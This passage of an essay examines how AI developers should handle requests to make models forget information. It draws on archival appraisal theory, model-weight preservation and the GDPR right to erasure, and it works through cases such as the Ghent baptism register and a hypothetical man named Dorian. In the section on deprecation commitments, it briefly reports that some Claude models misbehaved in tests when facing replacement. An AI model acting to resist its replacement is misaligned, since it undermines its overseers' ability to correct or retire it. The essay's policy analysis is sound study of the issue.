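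The *affected public* includes everyone who would lose something if the system forgot the information, such as the researchers who used ICE's records. They often know of uses that nobody else has considered. But nobody could ask for public comments on the woman's forum posts without publicizing the illness she wants forgotten. The public should therefore have a say in the rules for categories of requests, while the regulator checks a sample of individual decisions in private.

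| Party | What it knows | What it gains from forgetting | Decides alone | Decides jointly | Never decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person concerned | The harm to her | Privacy, perhaps a better reputation | Her own chats and saved memories | Her public posts | Other people's accounts of her |
| Developer | Where the information is and what removal would cost | Less legal risk, less evidence against it | What to exclude from future training | Removal from a trained model | Destruction of evidence about its own conduct |
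| Rights holder | What it owns and has licensed | Control, bargaining power | Whether to license or complain | Which works belong in the forget set | Whether a model may discuss its works |
| Regulator | Complaints across many companies | Less blame if harm occurs | Whether to investigate, and orders within its legal powers | Rules for categories of requests | Whether its own orders were lawful |
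| Court | The evidence that the parties bring | Nothing, if it is independent | Legal disputes and legal holds | The method and deadline, with technical advice | What is worth remembering in general |
| State | Threats it cannot publish | Security, silence about its failures | Nothing in other people's systems | Removal of hazardous knowledge | Removal of criticism of itself |
| Affected public | Uses that others overlook | Protection from dangerous knowledge | Nothing | Rules for categories of requests | One private person's request |

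### Shared decisions and millions of requests

Involving all these people would take a lot of time. If three people each spent an hour on every request that Google received in 2024, the work would take about 540,000 hours, or a year for roughly 300 full-time staff. Google could afford that, but smaller developers could not, and other kinds of request arrive in far greater numbers. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* puts the number of copyright removal requests that Google Search processed in 2025 at 5 billion, which is too many for any committee to read.

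Copyright removals also show the effects of having software do nearly everything. Van der Sar, in *Google’s Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, reports that in November 2026 most of the addresses submitted by the largest sender were not in Google's search index. When requests take almost no effort to send, their number is a poor measure of how many real decisions somebody has to make.

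Archivists handle large numbers of records by sharing the decision about each category and leaving individual items to clerks. The public commented on the schedule that covered all the detainees' files, not on each file. A developer, a regulator and patients' groups could similarly agree on a rule that lets a private person have her own posts about her health removed on request. Staff or software could then apply the rule to thousands of people and refer cases it does not clearly cover for review, such as a post by a politician or one that quotes another patient. Google's software already sorts requests roughly this way, although Google writes its own detailed criteria, following guidance from regulators and courts.

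When decisions are made by category, one mistake affects everything in the category. For decades, the mistaken belief about duplicate FBI files shaped what the bureau could destroy. So the people who make a rule should look at real examples first, and someone independent should keep checking a random sample of the decisions made under it. Judging by Google's figures, this checking would probably matter most in categories where the company refuses half of requests, and much less in those where it grants 99 percent.

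Making the rules can take years. ICE's schedule took more than four years to be approved, and the court then struck down that approval for five of its eleven kinds of records. The delay did limited harm, because an agency must keep its records until it has permission to destroy them. But while the woman on the patients' forum waited, the chatbot might go on naming her illness to strangers. The developer should therefore suppress the information as soon as she makes a plausible request, and wait for the others' views before deciding whether to change the model. If they turn her down, it can remove the filter in minutes.

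## Judging historical value

While a filter hides the woman's posts, somebody has to decide whether there is a good reason for the model to keep them. Historical value is the reason archivists have thought about hardest. People in fifty years may want to know what patients on that forum wrote to each other.

### What a record is evidence of

Schellenberg wanted archivists to judge whether records had value to anyone besides the office that made them, and he divided that value into two kinds. A record has *evidential value* for what it shows about the body that made it, such as how that body was organised and what it decided. It has *informational value* for the information it contains about the people, places and events that the body dealt with. A passenger list has mainly informational value, because it reveals a great deal about the passengers but little about the officials who collected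 it. A record can have both kinds of value. For example, a historian of a war may learn from the same dispatches what happened and what the government did about it.

A small selection of files can preserve most of the evidential value of an agency's records. Staff at the Office of Price Administration, which controlled prices and rationing in the United States during the Second World War, selected less than 1 percent of its records and covered every aspect of how the agency ran its main programmes.

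Informational value is harder to judge, and Schellenberg gave archivists three tests for it. They should check first whether the same information exists elsewhere in as complete and usable a form, then whether the records present it compactly and readably, and only then how important the information is. He put importance last because archivists can settle the first two tests by looking at the facts, but nobody can be certain what will matter, or to whom.

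He also observed that records about ordinary people usually matter in bulk. Thousands of land claims together show how settlers took over the American West, while a single claim may interest only the claimant's descendants. Similarly, the woman's 212 posts probably tell a historian very little that the rest of the forum doesn't, but the whole forum could be an excellent source on how patients lived with the illness. An archivist would be much more willing to discard her posts than the forum. But a developer who judges each request alone could agree to thousands of them, correctly each time, and still lose the forum.

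### The National Archives' questions

The US National Archives' appraisal policy (2007) begins with three categories of records that may deserve to be kept permanently: those that document the rights of citizens, the actions of federal officials, and the national experience. Agencies still destroy most records in these categories once they have finished with them.

The first category hardly applies to a model's weights. A naturalisation file can prove that somebody is a citizen, but no official would accept a chatbot's output as proof. A chat log is more useful, because it might show what a company's chatbot promised a customer. Weights are also a poor record of what officials did, unless a ministry used the model to sort benefit claims. In that case, the exact version it used is evidence of how it treated claimants. Most of what people ask chatbots to forget, including the forum posts, would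 fall under the national experience, which covers information about people, communities and social conditions. It is the loosest category, and the National Archives thinks much of the material in it isn't worth keeping.

Appraisers then work through a list of questions, which the policy requires them to consider together, not as if they were "adding up points". Several of the questions have clear answers for AI.

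An appraiser considers the *source and context* of records, meaning who made them and in the course of what work. Information in a model's weights does poorly on this criterion because training removes most of these details. The same text does better in the developer's training files, where it may still have a web address and a date.

*Usability* covers arrangement, physical condition and technical obstacles. Chat logs are easy to sort by user and date. Weights require special software and expensive chips, and a researcher can access their contents only by prompting the model.

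Records of decisions that set a precedent are more likely to be kept permanently than records of routine ones. This is a reason for a developer to keep its file on the first forum member whose posts it agreed to remove, and perhaps to discard its file on the two-thousandth, but it is no reason to keep any member's posts.

Records also gain value from *links to other permanent records*. In his newsletter Humane Ingenuity, the librarian Dan Cohen asks whether libraries should keep a model that a scholar used in published research, as well as a transcript of the conversation. Such links are a strong reason to keep a model that many published studies relied on. The National Archives also values records that help people find other records, and a model that can describe a lost pamphlet only vaguely might at least help a historian work out what to look for.

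*Cost* should matter only in marginal cases under the policy. Archives save money by destroying files, whereas AI developers save money by leaving their models unchanged. So if a developer says it is refusing a removal request in order to protect history, it is worth asking whether it would still refuse if removal were free.

The remaining criteria are research use and uniqueness. The National Archives calls future research potential the most difficult to determine, and advises appraisers to infer it from how researchers use the records now. Uniqueness is easier to check and usually determines whether the records are kept.

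### When the model is the last trace

When hundreds of libraries hold a novel, the historical case against making a model forget it is very weak, however important the novel.

The case for preserving material is stronger when the source exists only on a live website, because websites close. EFF, an American digital rights group, warns that some news publishers now block the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages, to control what AI companies can collect. If one of those publishers went out of business, its articles might survive in AI companies' training files and hardly anywhere else. Those files would be a far better record than the model's weights, because they contain the articles themselves. A developer that plans to delete both the files and their influence on the model should first check whether anyone else has a copy.

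When no other copy of a text survives, a model may hold the last trace of it. Schellenberg's treatment of the census helps in judging how much that trace is worth. The US Census Bureau had published so many statistics that the original forms, which recorded every household's details, might have seemed unnecessary. The National Archives kept the forms from 1790 to 1880 anyway, partly because anyone following a nationality group as it moved around the country had to identify its members by name. Apart from the passages the model memorised, its weights are more like the statistics than the forms.

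A model's paraphrase is weak evidence of what a source said. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of how academic fields use language models, points out that the models generally cite no specific sources, so historians struggle to check them. A model may also answer the same question differently each time, and it can be wrong about things that its training texts got right. For example, Talkie was trained only on texts from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). When a reader of the historian Benjamin Breen's newsletter, Res Obscura, asked it about the poet Wallace Stevens, it said he was born in Chelsea, Massachusetts, and credited him with several volumes of verse. Stevens was born in Reading, Pennsylvania, and had published one volume by 1930.

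We know about those mistakes only because other sources on Stevens survive. If the model were the only surviving source, nobody could tell which of its statements were wrong. A passage that the model reproduced word for word would be better evidence, particularly if a second, separately trained model reproduced the same one, but a historian still might not learn who wrote it or when.

Some archives use AI in a way that avoids this problem. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history* describes assistants at the European Parliament's archives and Luxembourg's national library that search an index of the records and pass what they find to a language model, which writes the answer. A reader who doubts the answer can check the document, but only while the document exists, which is another reason to save sources before worrying about weights.

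### The model as a record

According to DHNow's summary of *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?*, Breen argues that language models are themselves historical texts. In Schellenberg's terms, the GPT-4o of 2024 has informational value for what it shows about the language and common beliefs of its time, and evidential value for what it shows about OpenAI, such as what the company trained it to refuse, how it flattered people, and which subjects it handled badly.

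Schellenberg gave good reasons not to accept a summary in place of the original, and they apply to the descriptions companies publish of their models. He thought agencies' annual reports were too brief and uncritical. He also rejected a proposal by W. J. Wilson, a historian at the Office of Price Administration, that the agency could destroy many files once somebody had written a satisfactory history from them. An official historian may be biased or too close to events, and later historians need the evidence to reach a different view. A researcher in 2060 who suspected that a 2025 safety report was too generous would want to run the model it described.

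Many models are already unavailable to the public. Vale.Rocks' *AI model history is being lost* points out that when a company offers a model only through its own servers, nobody else can save a copy, and lists the ChatGPT of 2022 among the lost models. A company may still have the weights, but outsiders cannot know unless it tells them.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and to store the transcript with its own report on how people had used the model. It gave four reasons: some users are attached to particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and,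 most speculatively, models might have interests of their own. Only the research reason has much to do with historical value. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other labs, but that practical access to old models remained unsolved.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request. It also gave the model a newsletter for its essays. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company isn't promising the same for every model, because the cost of keeping models in service rises roughly in line with their number. Anthropic retired six more Claude models from its own platforms between February and August 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*, which acknowledges that researchers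 lose access as a result. The company hopes to make past models public again at some point.

*Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that keeping one large model's weights for thirty years, with backups, would cost about $10,000, less than 0.1 percent of the cost of training it. A more serious problem, which the post also raises, is that a lab could delete the weights without telling anyone. The post proposes that labs store them in a way that lets others verify they still exist.

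An archivist would also worry that a company keeping its own weights decides who may see them, and that a promise to keep them for the company's lifetime would end when the company fails, just when its historians would most want the records. Federal agencies avoid both problems by handing their permanent records to the National Archives, but no public archive has a similar arrangement with AI developers.

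Some users would rather have the weights made public. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes the campaign to get it back. In October one supporter, who posts as BlueBeba, proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence, without the training data or methods. He complained that OpenAI had retired the model as outdated while treating it as too valuable to ever release.

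That complaint is fair, but OpenAI could not undo publishing the weights, even if the model turned out to have memorised somebody's address. *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (2024) argues for balancing developers' reasonable interest in restricting old models against the value of keeping them for research. Letting approved researchers use old models on the company's or an archive's own machines would seem to provide most of the historical benefit with much less of the risk.

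Even a locked copy conflicts with forgetting. If a developer retrains its chatbot without the woman's posts but keeps the old weights for historians, those weights still carry the influence of her posts. This may be a reasonable compromise, since strangers can no longer use the old version to learn about her, but the developer shouldn't tell her that the posts are gone. *Model Weight Preservation is not enough*, another forum post, recommends also saving the training data so that someone could recreate the model exactly, which would make the conflict worse.

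### Models that stop at a date

Historians and computer scientists have started to train language models only on text written up to a chosen year. This excludes later material on a very large scale, rather than making a model unlearn it. Talkie has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of old books, newspapers, patents and court cases. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model, TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913.

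To check that the cutoff had worked, they measured how improbable each model found descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model gives a description the probability *P*, its surprise is

surprise = −log₂(*P*) / length of the description in bytes

A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ scores 2 bits per byte. The historical models' scores rose for events after their cutoffs, while the scores of Llama 3.1, an ordinary modern model, stayed comparatively flat.

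Models trained on historical texts can still pick up later knowledge. Talkie could correctly name the US president in 1936. An earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produced the phrase "Digitized by Google", which scanning had added to the books. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and similar traces, but don't claim to have caught everything. If researchers have trouble keeping out a whole century of later text, a developer that excludes one person's posts from a modern collection should expect to miss some copies.

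Historians can use such a model to study how people today view the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to interact with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and to predict whether it would judge certain situations good, bad or neither. People tend to believe that earlier generations were more moral than their own, and this belief weakened more among those who used Talkie. Yakura and colleagues note that talking to Talkie doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed, and that the two models differ in more than their cutoff dates.

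The training texts are also a narrow sample of the past. Harvard Library's digitised books supplied 97.7 percent of TypewriterLM's collection. Trial proceedings from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where servants and pickpockets gave evidence, supplied 0.07 percent. If a historian asked TypewriterLM what Victorians thought about theft, the answer would mostly reflect the views of people whose books were in Harvard's library.

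These projects suggest that saving texts is more important than saving model weights. Researchers could build a model of 1913 because libraries had kept the texts, but nobody could have recovered those texts from the model. If people in 2100 want a model of the 2020s that suits their own questions, they will need texts from the 2020s, because today's weights will be a poor substitute.

### The argument for keeping everything

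The best argument for refusing to forget anything is that nobody can foresee what will turn out to matter. Destruction is permanent, so we should keep whatever we can. The National Archives concedes in its policy that records of little use today may become very useful, and that it is even harder to predict which topics people will care about.

In *Imponderable Matters*, Lockwood (1990) describes how social history, women's history and African American history gave historians new subjects in the decades after Schellenberg wrote, while the National Archives went on relying mainly on his guidance. Schellenberg advised giving ordinary people's records less weight individually than in bulk, which looks sensible. But he also advised favouring the records of important people, and that looks less sound once historians want to know about everyone else.

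Archivists give several reasons for not keeping everything, and one is cost. Schellenberg thought that even the richest country could not afford the storage and staff. This reason is much weaker for digital files, and it has almost no weight for a model's weights, which can be stored for thirty years for $10,000. But storage prices leave out the greater harm of keeping information in a chatbot, which falls on the people the information concerns. The chatbot might, for example, reveal a woman's illness to an employer.

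Archivists also say that keeping everything makes the important records hard to find. Schellenberg quoted British archivists who feared that the historian of the future would be "submerged in the flood of written evidences". The J. Paul Getty Trust, in its *Appraisal Principles* (2019), tells its staff never to use the archive as a "dumping ground" for things kept "just in case". Search software, and now AI, makes this much less of a problem than it was when Schellenberg wrote in 1956, because a historian can have a model read a million pages and pick out the fifty that are relevant.

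I think most archivists would agree that a better reply is that the argument would justify keeping almost everything. Schellenberg remarked that any scholar with a little ingenuity can find a plausible reason to keep almost every record ever made. If unforeseeable value is a reason to keep the woman's posts, it is equally a reason to keep every deleted draft and every private message. It gives no basis for choosing between two records, so the chance that something might be interesting one day is not enough to outweigh a real reason to remove it, such as serious harm to a living person.

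Finally, the record was never complete. Schellenberg noticed that important decisions often leave the fewest documents, because officials make them in meetings or by telephone. MetaArchivist adds that any AI system built on an archive lacks the records destroyed earlier, which are nearly all of them, and may mistake what survived for a full account of what happened. A chatbot's training data has similar gaps, because developers filter it and many people never post anything. These gaps undermine the idea that forgetting would spoil a complete record, but they don't show that further losses are harmless. Someone could reasonably answer that a record already missing so much shouldn't lose more.

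To deal with this uncertainty, Schellenberg suggested that archives use different criteria, so that one might preserve what another discards. This is a reason to be wary of a single removal list that every AI developer follows, since one mistake on it would affect every model. The woman would still want every chatbot to forget her posts, and Schellenberg's suggestion gives her no reason to accept less. The suggestion makes more sense for topics and published works, because one company may still have what another removes by mistake.

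The argument from unforeseeable value is strongest when the model holds the last trace of something and keeping it would hurt no living person. In that case, before removing anything, the developer could ask the model for everything it can still reproduce and save the answers with the date and the model's name, labeled as a machine's reconstruction. If the text describes a living person's illness, saving the answers would repeat the harm that person complained about. European data protection law makes an exception to the right to erasure for archiving in the public interest, but it is hard to count a chatbot that answers strangers' questions as an archive.

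## Judging a person's claim to be forgotten

A historian in 2076 might be glad that a model had kept the woman's forum posts, but in the meantime the woman has to live with what the chatbot tells people. Courts and regulators have spent more than a decade working out the limits of the right to erasure in European law, mostly in disputes over search engines. Philosophers have asked the more basic question of whether people can owe it to someone to forget.

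### Can there be a duty to forget?

The legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued in *Delete* (2009) that computers had made remembering the default instead of forgetting. He worried that people would become unable to judge someone by what she is like now. One of his examples is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist. In 2006 a US border guard searched for his name online, found an article in which he mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s, and turned him away.

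The claim that people used to forget is a little too simple, since a village could remember a theft for fifty years. Even where it is true, it doesn't show that people ought to forget.

Rima Basu argues in *The Importance of Forgetting* (2022) that remembering can wrong someone when it unjustly fixes who they are, and that others can then have a duty to forget. Who we are depends partly on how others see us, so a person who wants to change needs some help from them. If everyone goes on treating a man as the thief he was at nineteen, he can hardly become anything else. People can't forget on command, but they can stop bringing a subject up, and a developer can do considerably more to make an AI system forget.

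The main objection is that other people have a claim to the truth. A patient choosing a surgeon would want to know that the surgeon lost her licence last year, and the victims of a crime may find it cruel if everyone else forgets it. Basu's argument can allow for this, because it isn't unjust to remember something that still bears on how people should treat someone. But then the argument depends mostly on the word "unjustly", and somebody still has to decide what is unjust in each case. Canada's courts faced a painful version of this problem over testimony from survivors of the country's residential schools.

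Her argument seems to apply more strongly to chatbots than to search engines. A search engine returns a list of pages, often with dates, and the reader decides what to make of them. A chatbot asked about someone writes a short biography, in which one old accusation may take up a third of the space.

### The test in Article 17

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable living person, including false information. Under Article 17, a person can have such data erased if at least one of six grounds applies:

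1. The organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
2. The person withdraws her consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data.
3. She objects, and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue.
4. The organisation used the data unlawfully.
5. Another law requires the organisation to erase them.
6. An online service collected them from her when she was a child.

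Objection matters most for AI training because developers rarely ask the people in their training data for consent. They usually rely on "legitimate interest" instead. This legal basis allows an organisation to use personal data if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Someone who objects has to explain what about their situation makes the use a problem. The woman could explain that the posts reveal her illness and that she uses her own name at work. The developer then has to show compelling reasons to carry on.

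Even if a ground applies, the organisation can refuse to the extent that it needs the data for one of five purposes: freedom of expression and information; a legal duty or official task; public health; archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would seriously impair that work; and legal claims. An exception may cover only part of a request. A developer facing a lawsuit might have to keep a chat log as evidence, but that would not justify continuing to train models on it.

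The organisation normally has one month to respond, or three if the request is complicated. People have a separate right under Article 16 to have inaccurate data corrected.

### The baptism register

A Belgian case now before the EU's Court of Justice involves both the right to object and the archiving exception. A man baptised as a child asked the Catholic diocese of Ghent to delete every reference to him. The diocese recorded that he had left the Church and crossed out his details, but left them legible. Belgium's data protection authority ordered it to erase them. Ireland's regulator, by contrast, had accepted that a note in the register could be enough for such requests, according to BvD's *Pursuing Religion Is a Fundamental Right, but So Is Data Protection*. The diocese challenged the Belgian order in a Brussels court, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

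The Court of Justice of the EU has not yet decided the case, C-12/25. It held a hearing in June 2026, and the Catholic news site InfoVaticana expects a judgment in 2027 (*El Tribunal de Justicia de la UE resolverá en 2027*, 2026). So far there is only the opinion of Advocate General Laila Medina, which advises the judges but does not bind them. The Court's *Abogada General Medina* (2026) summarises her reasoning, which follows the GDPR's test almost step by step.

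Medina thinks the regulation applies, because the register is an organised set of personal data and the Church's autonomy doesn't exempt it. The diocese could lawfully hold the man's details without his consent until he objected, but now it needs compelling reasons to keep them. Preventing anyone from being baptised twice could be one, since Catholics can receive the sacrament only once. The Belgian court would have to decide whether keeping his name is necessary for that. It would also have to weigh the Church's religious freedom against his, considering why he asked and how a refusal would affect him.

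If the diocese loses on that point, it could still rely on the archiving exception. Medina reads the exception narrowly, as covering only archives that serve society as a whole, rest on a legal duty to keep records, and give public authorities or the public some access.

If that fails too, she thinks the diocese would have to make his details unreadable, not just cross out the entry, so that nobody could easily identify him. It could keep the fact that a baptism took place there on that day, and it wouldn't have to tear out any pages.

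According to The Catholic Herald's *EU bishops defend baptismal records against GDPR right to erasure* (2026), the EU's Catholic bishops object that a baptism register documents a lasting historical and sacramental fact and isn't a list of members. They have a point, because the man was baptised whatever he believes now, and a historian of Ghent would want the register to reflect that. Medina's remedy would preserve the event without the name. That might satisfy a historian counting baptisms, but it would be useless to a priest checking whether a particular man had been baptised, or to the man's great-grandchildren.

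An AI developer would struggle to meet Medina's conditions for an archive. No law requires it to preserve what its model learned from the woman's posts, and the public can't inspect the weights. A national archive holding a sealed copy would have a much better case. Her view of the crossed-out entry is also awkward for developers that present a filter as erasure, because a filter leaves the information in place too.

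### Google Spain and the criteria for search results

Most of the experience with these balancing judgments comes from search engines. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two short notices about the auction of Mario Costeja González's property to pay his social security debts. More than ten years later, they still came up when people searched for his name. Spain's regulator let the newspaper keep them online, because it had published them on a ministry's orders, but told Google to stop linking to them.

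In May 2014 the Court of Justice agreed that Google was responsible for its own use of the data, separately from the newspaper. It reasoned that a search on someone's name gathers scattered facts into a profile that hardly anyone could have put together otherwise. Information that was lawful to publish can become irrelevant or excessive with time, and the person does not have to prove that it harmed him. As a rule, his rights outweigh the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page under his name, unless there is a reason to decide otherwise, such as his role in public life.

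The distinction between publishers and search engines also applies well to AI. A newspaper may have good reasons to keep an article about a person in its archive that don't justify a chatbot repeating it to everyone who asks about that person.

In November 2014 Europe's data protection regulators published thirteen criteria for judging requests to delist search results about a person. They advised search engines to consider whether the person has a public role, as politicians, senior officials, business leaders and members of regulated professions often do. Inaccurate or outdated information is a reason to delist, as is sensitive information, such as details of someone's health or religion. The regulators gave particular weight to requests about a person's childhood. They also considered harm, including the risk of stalking or identity theft, and whether journalists had published the information.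 Reports of old, minor offences were better candidates for delisting than reports of recent, serious ones.

No formula combines the criteria, and in two English cases from 2018 they led to different results for people with similar complaints. Two businessmen, known in court as NT1 and NT2, had been to prison many years earlier and wanted Google to delist reports about their convictions. NT1 had conspired to produce false accounts, was still in business and had shown no remorse, so the judge, Mark Warby, refused. NT2 had conspired to intercept communications. Warby found that he was genuinely sorry and that his offence had little bearing on his current work, and ordered Google to delist the reports.

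Two later judgments of the Court of Justice are useful for deciding claims about chatbots. In *GC and Others* (2019), the court held that even when a search engine is allowed to keep linking to reports of an old prosecution, it must put pages that give the current legal position first. In *TU and RE* (2022), it held that someone who says a page is false must provide the evidence that could reasonably be expected of them, but doesn't have to win a lawsuit against the publisher first. The search engine doesn't have to investigate the claim itself, but if the evidence plainly shows that the page is false, it must delist it.

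### Does a model contain personal data?

People can have personal data erased from a model only if the model contains it. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, only fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them. On that view, people could object to a chatbot's answers and to the training files, but had no claim on the model's weights.

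The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. The Board considers such a model anonymous only if two risks are insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The first is that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and the second is that someone could obtain such data by asking it questions, on purpose or by accident. A developer that claims its model is anonymous must be able to support the claim, for instance with the results of tests in which people attacked the model to make it reveal its training data.

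Large chatbots will often fail this test, since they memorise some of their training data and anyone can question them. If a stranger asks about the woman and the chatbot names her illness because it learned it from her posts, then under the Board's approach the model contains her personal data. The Opinion is much less clear about what she can then demand. The Board says a developer could help justify its use of the data by letting people request erasure even when no Article 17 ground applies, or by using techniques that remove data after training. It doesn't explain what would count as erasing somebody from the weights.

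### When the information was never true

Some people want a chatbot to forget false information about them. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking everything about the person.

OpenAI seems to have used something like this remedy for several other people. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers rather than write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had described as a criminal in a bribery scandal in which he was the whistleblower. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. ChatGPT also blocked the name David Mayer, which OpenAI said a tool had flagged by mistake. Blocking a name is a poor way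 to correct an error, because it also hides accurate information about the person and affects everyone who shares the name.

A second complaint from noyb, in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely told him that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison, but it gave his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. OpenAI had since let ChatGPT search the web, and it had stopped repeating the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

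That is possible, but there was probably no document for OpenAI to delete. Even a model retrained without any page about Holmen might have produced a false claim about him. For invented claims, the most useful remedies are giving the chatbot a reliable source or training it to decline questions it lacks the information to answer. If neither works, the developer can block the claim. Erasure makes more sense when the falsehood came from a page in the training data.

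### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other laws. The part on personal data is still a proposal. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The Commission, the member states and Parliament can negotiate a final text only after that.

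The member states would amend the GDPR to say that companies may use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that developers often rely on this basis already, that they would still have to weigh it against the interests of the people concerned, and that the right to object would remain. noyb's *AI* calls the same text a "digital expropriation" that would normally let AI companies' profits prevail over privacy. They disagree about whether any real weighing would remain if the law named AI training as a legitimate interest. The EU's data protection regulators thought the addition unnecessary, according to slides titled *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

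For people who want to be forgotten, the right to object may matter more. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the Commission's proposal would have given them an "unconditional" right, so the woman could have objected without giving a reason. The member states' text refers to the ordinary right in Article 21, which noyb describes as an opt-out in specific cases. If that version becomes law, she would have to give reasons.

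The proposal also covers sensitive data, such as health information, that end up in training data by accident. The Commission's wording, as reprinted by CED (2026), a dentists' association, requires a developer that finds such data in its datasets or its model to remove them unless this would take disproportionate effort. According to Cornelißen's summary, the member states would allow an exception where removal is technically impossible, but the developer would then have to keep the data out of its outputs. EU law would thus accept suppression instead of erasure in some cases. This is realistic about what developers can do, but it also gives them a reason to conclude that removal is impossible.

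### Deletion rights in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, though some states give their residents narrower rights. Californians can ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them, and since 2025 the state's definition of personal information has expressly included information held in AI systems that can output it. But the law excludes much publicly available information, including what people have made public themselves, so it would probably do little for the woman on the forum. Constitutional protection for free speech also makes it hard to force people to remove true information they published lawfully.

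People can still sue over false statements, but their prospects are mixed. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the answer and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

### Dorian's biography

Suppose that Dorian, who lives in Ireland, ran a small company that fitted kitchens. It collapsed in 2009, and eleven customers lost their deposits. A local newspaper published three articles in which two of the customers accused him of fraud. The police investigated, and in 2011 prosecutors decided not to charge him, because the company's records showed that a supplier had taken the money and gone bankrupt. The newspaper took the articles down in 2014, but an AI developer had already copied them into its training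 data.

Dorian now works as a payroll clerk in a hospital. In 2026 a recruiter asks a chatbot about him and reads that he is "a former businessman who defrauded eleven customers". Dorian asks the developer to make the chatbot forget the allegations and everything about his old company.

As with the woman's posts, the developer should block the claim while it considers the request. It should block only answers that connect this Dorian with fraud, not every answer that mentions his name. Another man with the same name might have a real fraud conviction in Leeds, and neither man would benefit if the chatbot confused the two or refused to discuss either.

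It then has to decide whether the GDPR applies to the model as well as the files. The chatbot produced the accusation in reply to an ordinary question, and the developer can find the three articles in its training data. Under the Board's approach, this is good evidence that the model contains his personal data.

Dorian has two complaints. "Defrauded" is inaccurate on the evidence he can show, so he can ask for a correction. It's true that two customers accused him, so for that part he has to object and ask for erasure. He sends the prosecutors' letter and explains that he is looking for work. The developer replies that it has a legitimate interest in training on news. That may be a good reason to want millions of articles, but it isn't a compelling reason to keep these three.

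The criteria for search results mostly favour him:

| Criterion | Dorian's case | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Public role | He is a payroll clerk | Forgetting |
| Accuracy | Two customers accused him, but the evidence doesn't support "defrauded" | Forgetting, or at least correcting |
| Age | The events are 17 years old | Forgetting |
| Sensitivity | A criminal allegation that never led to a charge | Forgetting |
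| Childhood | He was an adult | Neither |
| Harm | He could lose a job | Forgetting |
| Other people's interests | His work involves other people's money | Keeping |

The last row matters because an employer has good reason to care whether a payroll clerk has stolen money, and a decision not to prosecute doesn't prove innocence. But the chatbot presented an accusation to the recruiter as if it were a finding and left out the prosecutors' decision. A lawful background check would serve the employer better.

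None of the exceptions in Article 17 helps the developer much. Freedom of expression is the strongest, because the collapse of a company that owed people money was a proper subject for a local newspaper. But the newspaper has stopped publishing the articles, Dorian has no public role, and nobody is still debating the matter. The developer isn't running an archive in Medina's sense. The local library has the printed newspapers, so a historian of the town would lose nothing. The customers' lawsuits ended years ago, so nobody needs the files as evidence.

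Dorian's claim about the allegations should therefore succeed. The developer should delete the articles, and any copies it can find, from its training files and search index, and leave them out of future training. The current model is a harder case because the developer may be unable to show that it has removed the articles' influence. The developer should keep the block in place for as long as it offers that model, and tell him that the weights may still carry traces of the articles. If he thinks that isn't enough, he can complain to Ireland's data protection regulator.

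Suppose a man whose kitchen company failed while holding customers' deposits wants a chatbot to forget both him and the company. A consumer organisation's 2012 report on forty such failures is still online, and it names his company but not him. His claim should fail as far as it concerns the company. People may want to know how often such firms fail, and the chatbot can discuss the report without mentioning him. His objection covers only information about him, and the people who lost money also have a claim to the company's history.

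Different facts could reverse the result. If a court had convicted Dorian of fraud in 2023, or if he now ran another firm that took deposits, his customers would have a strong interest in knowing about his past, as people dealing with NT1 did. If he had never been charged but were standing for election as the town's treasurer, voters could reasonably ask about 2009. The chatbot should answer them and, following *GC and Others*, give the prosecutors' decision before the accusation.

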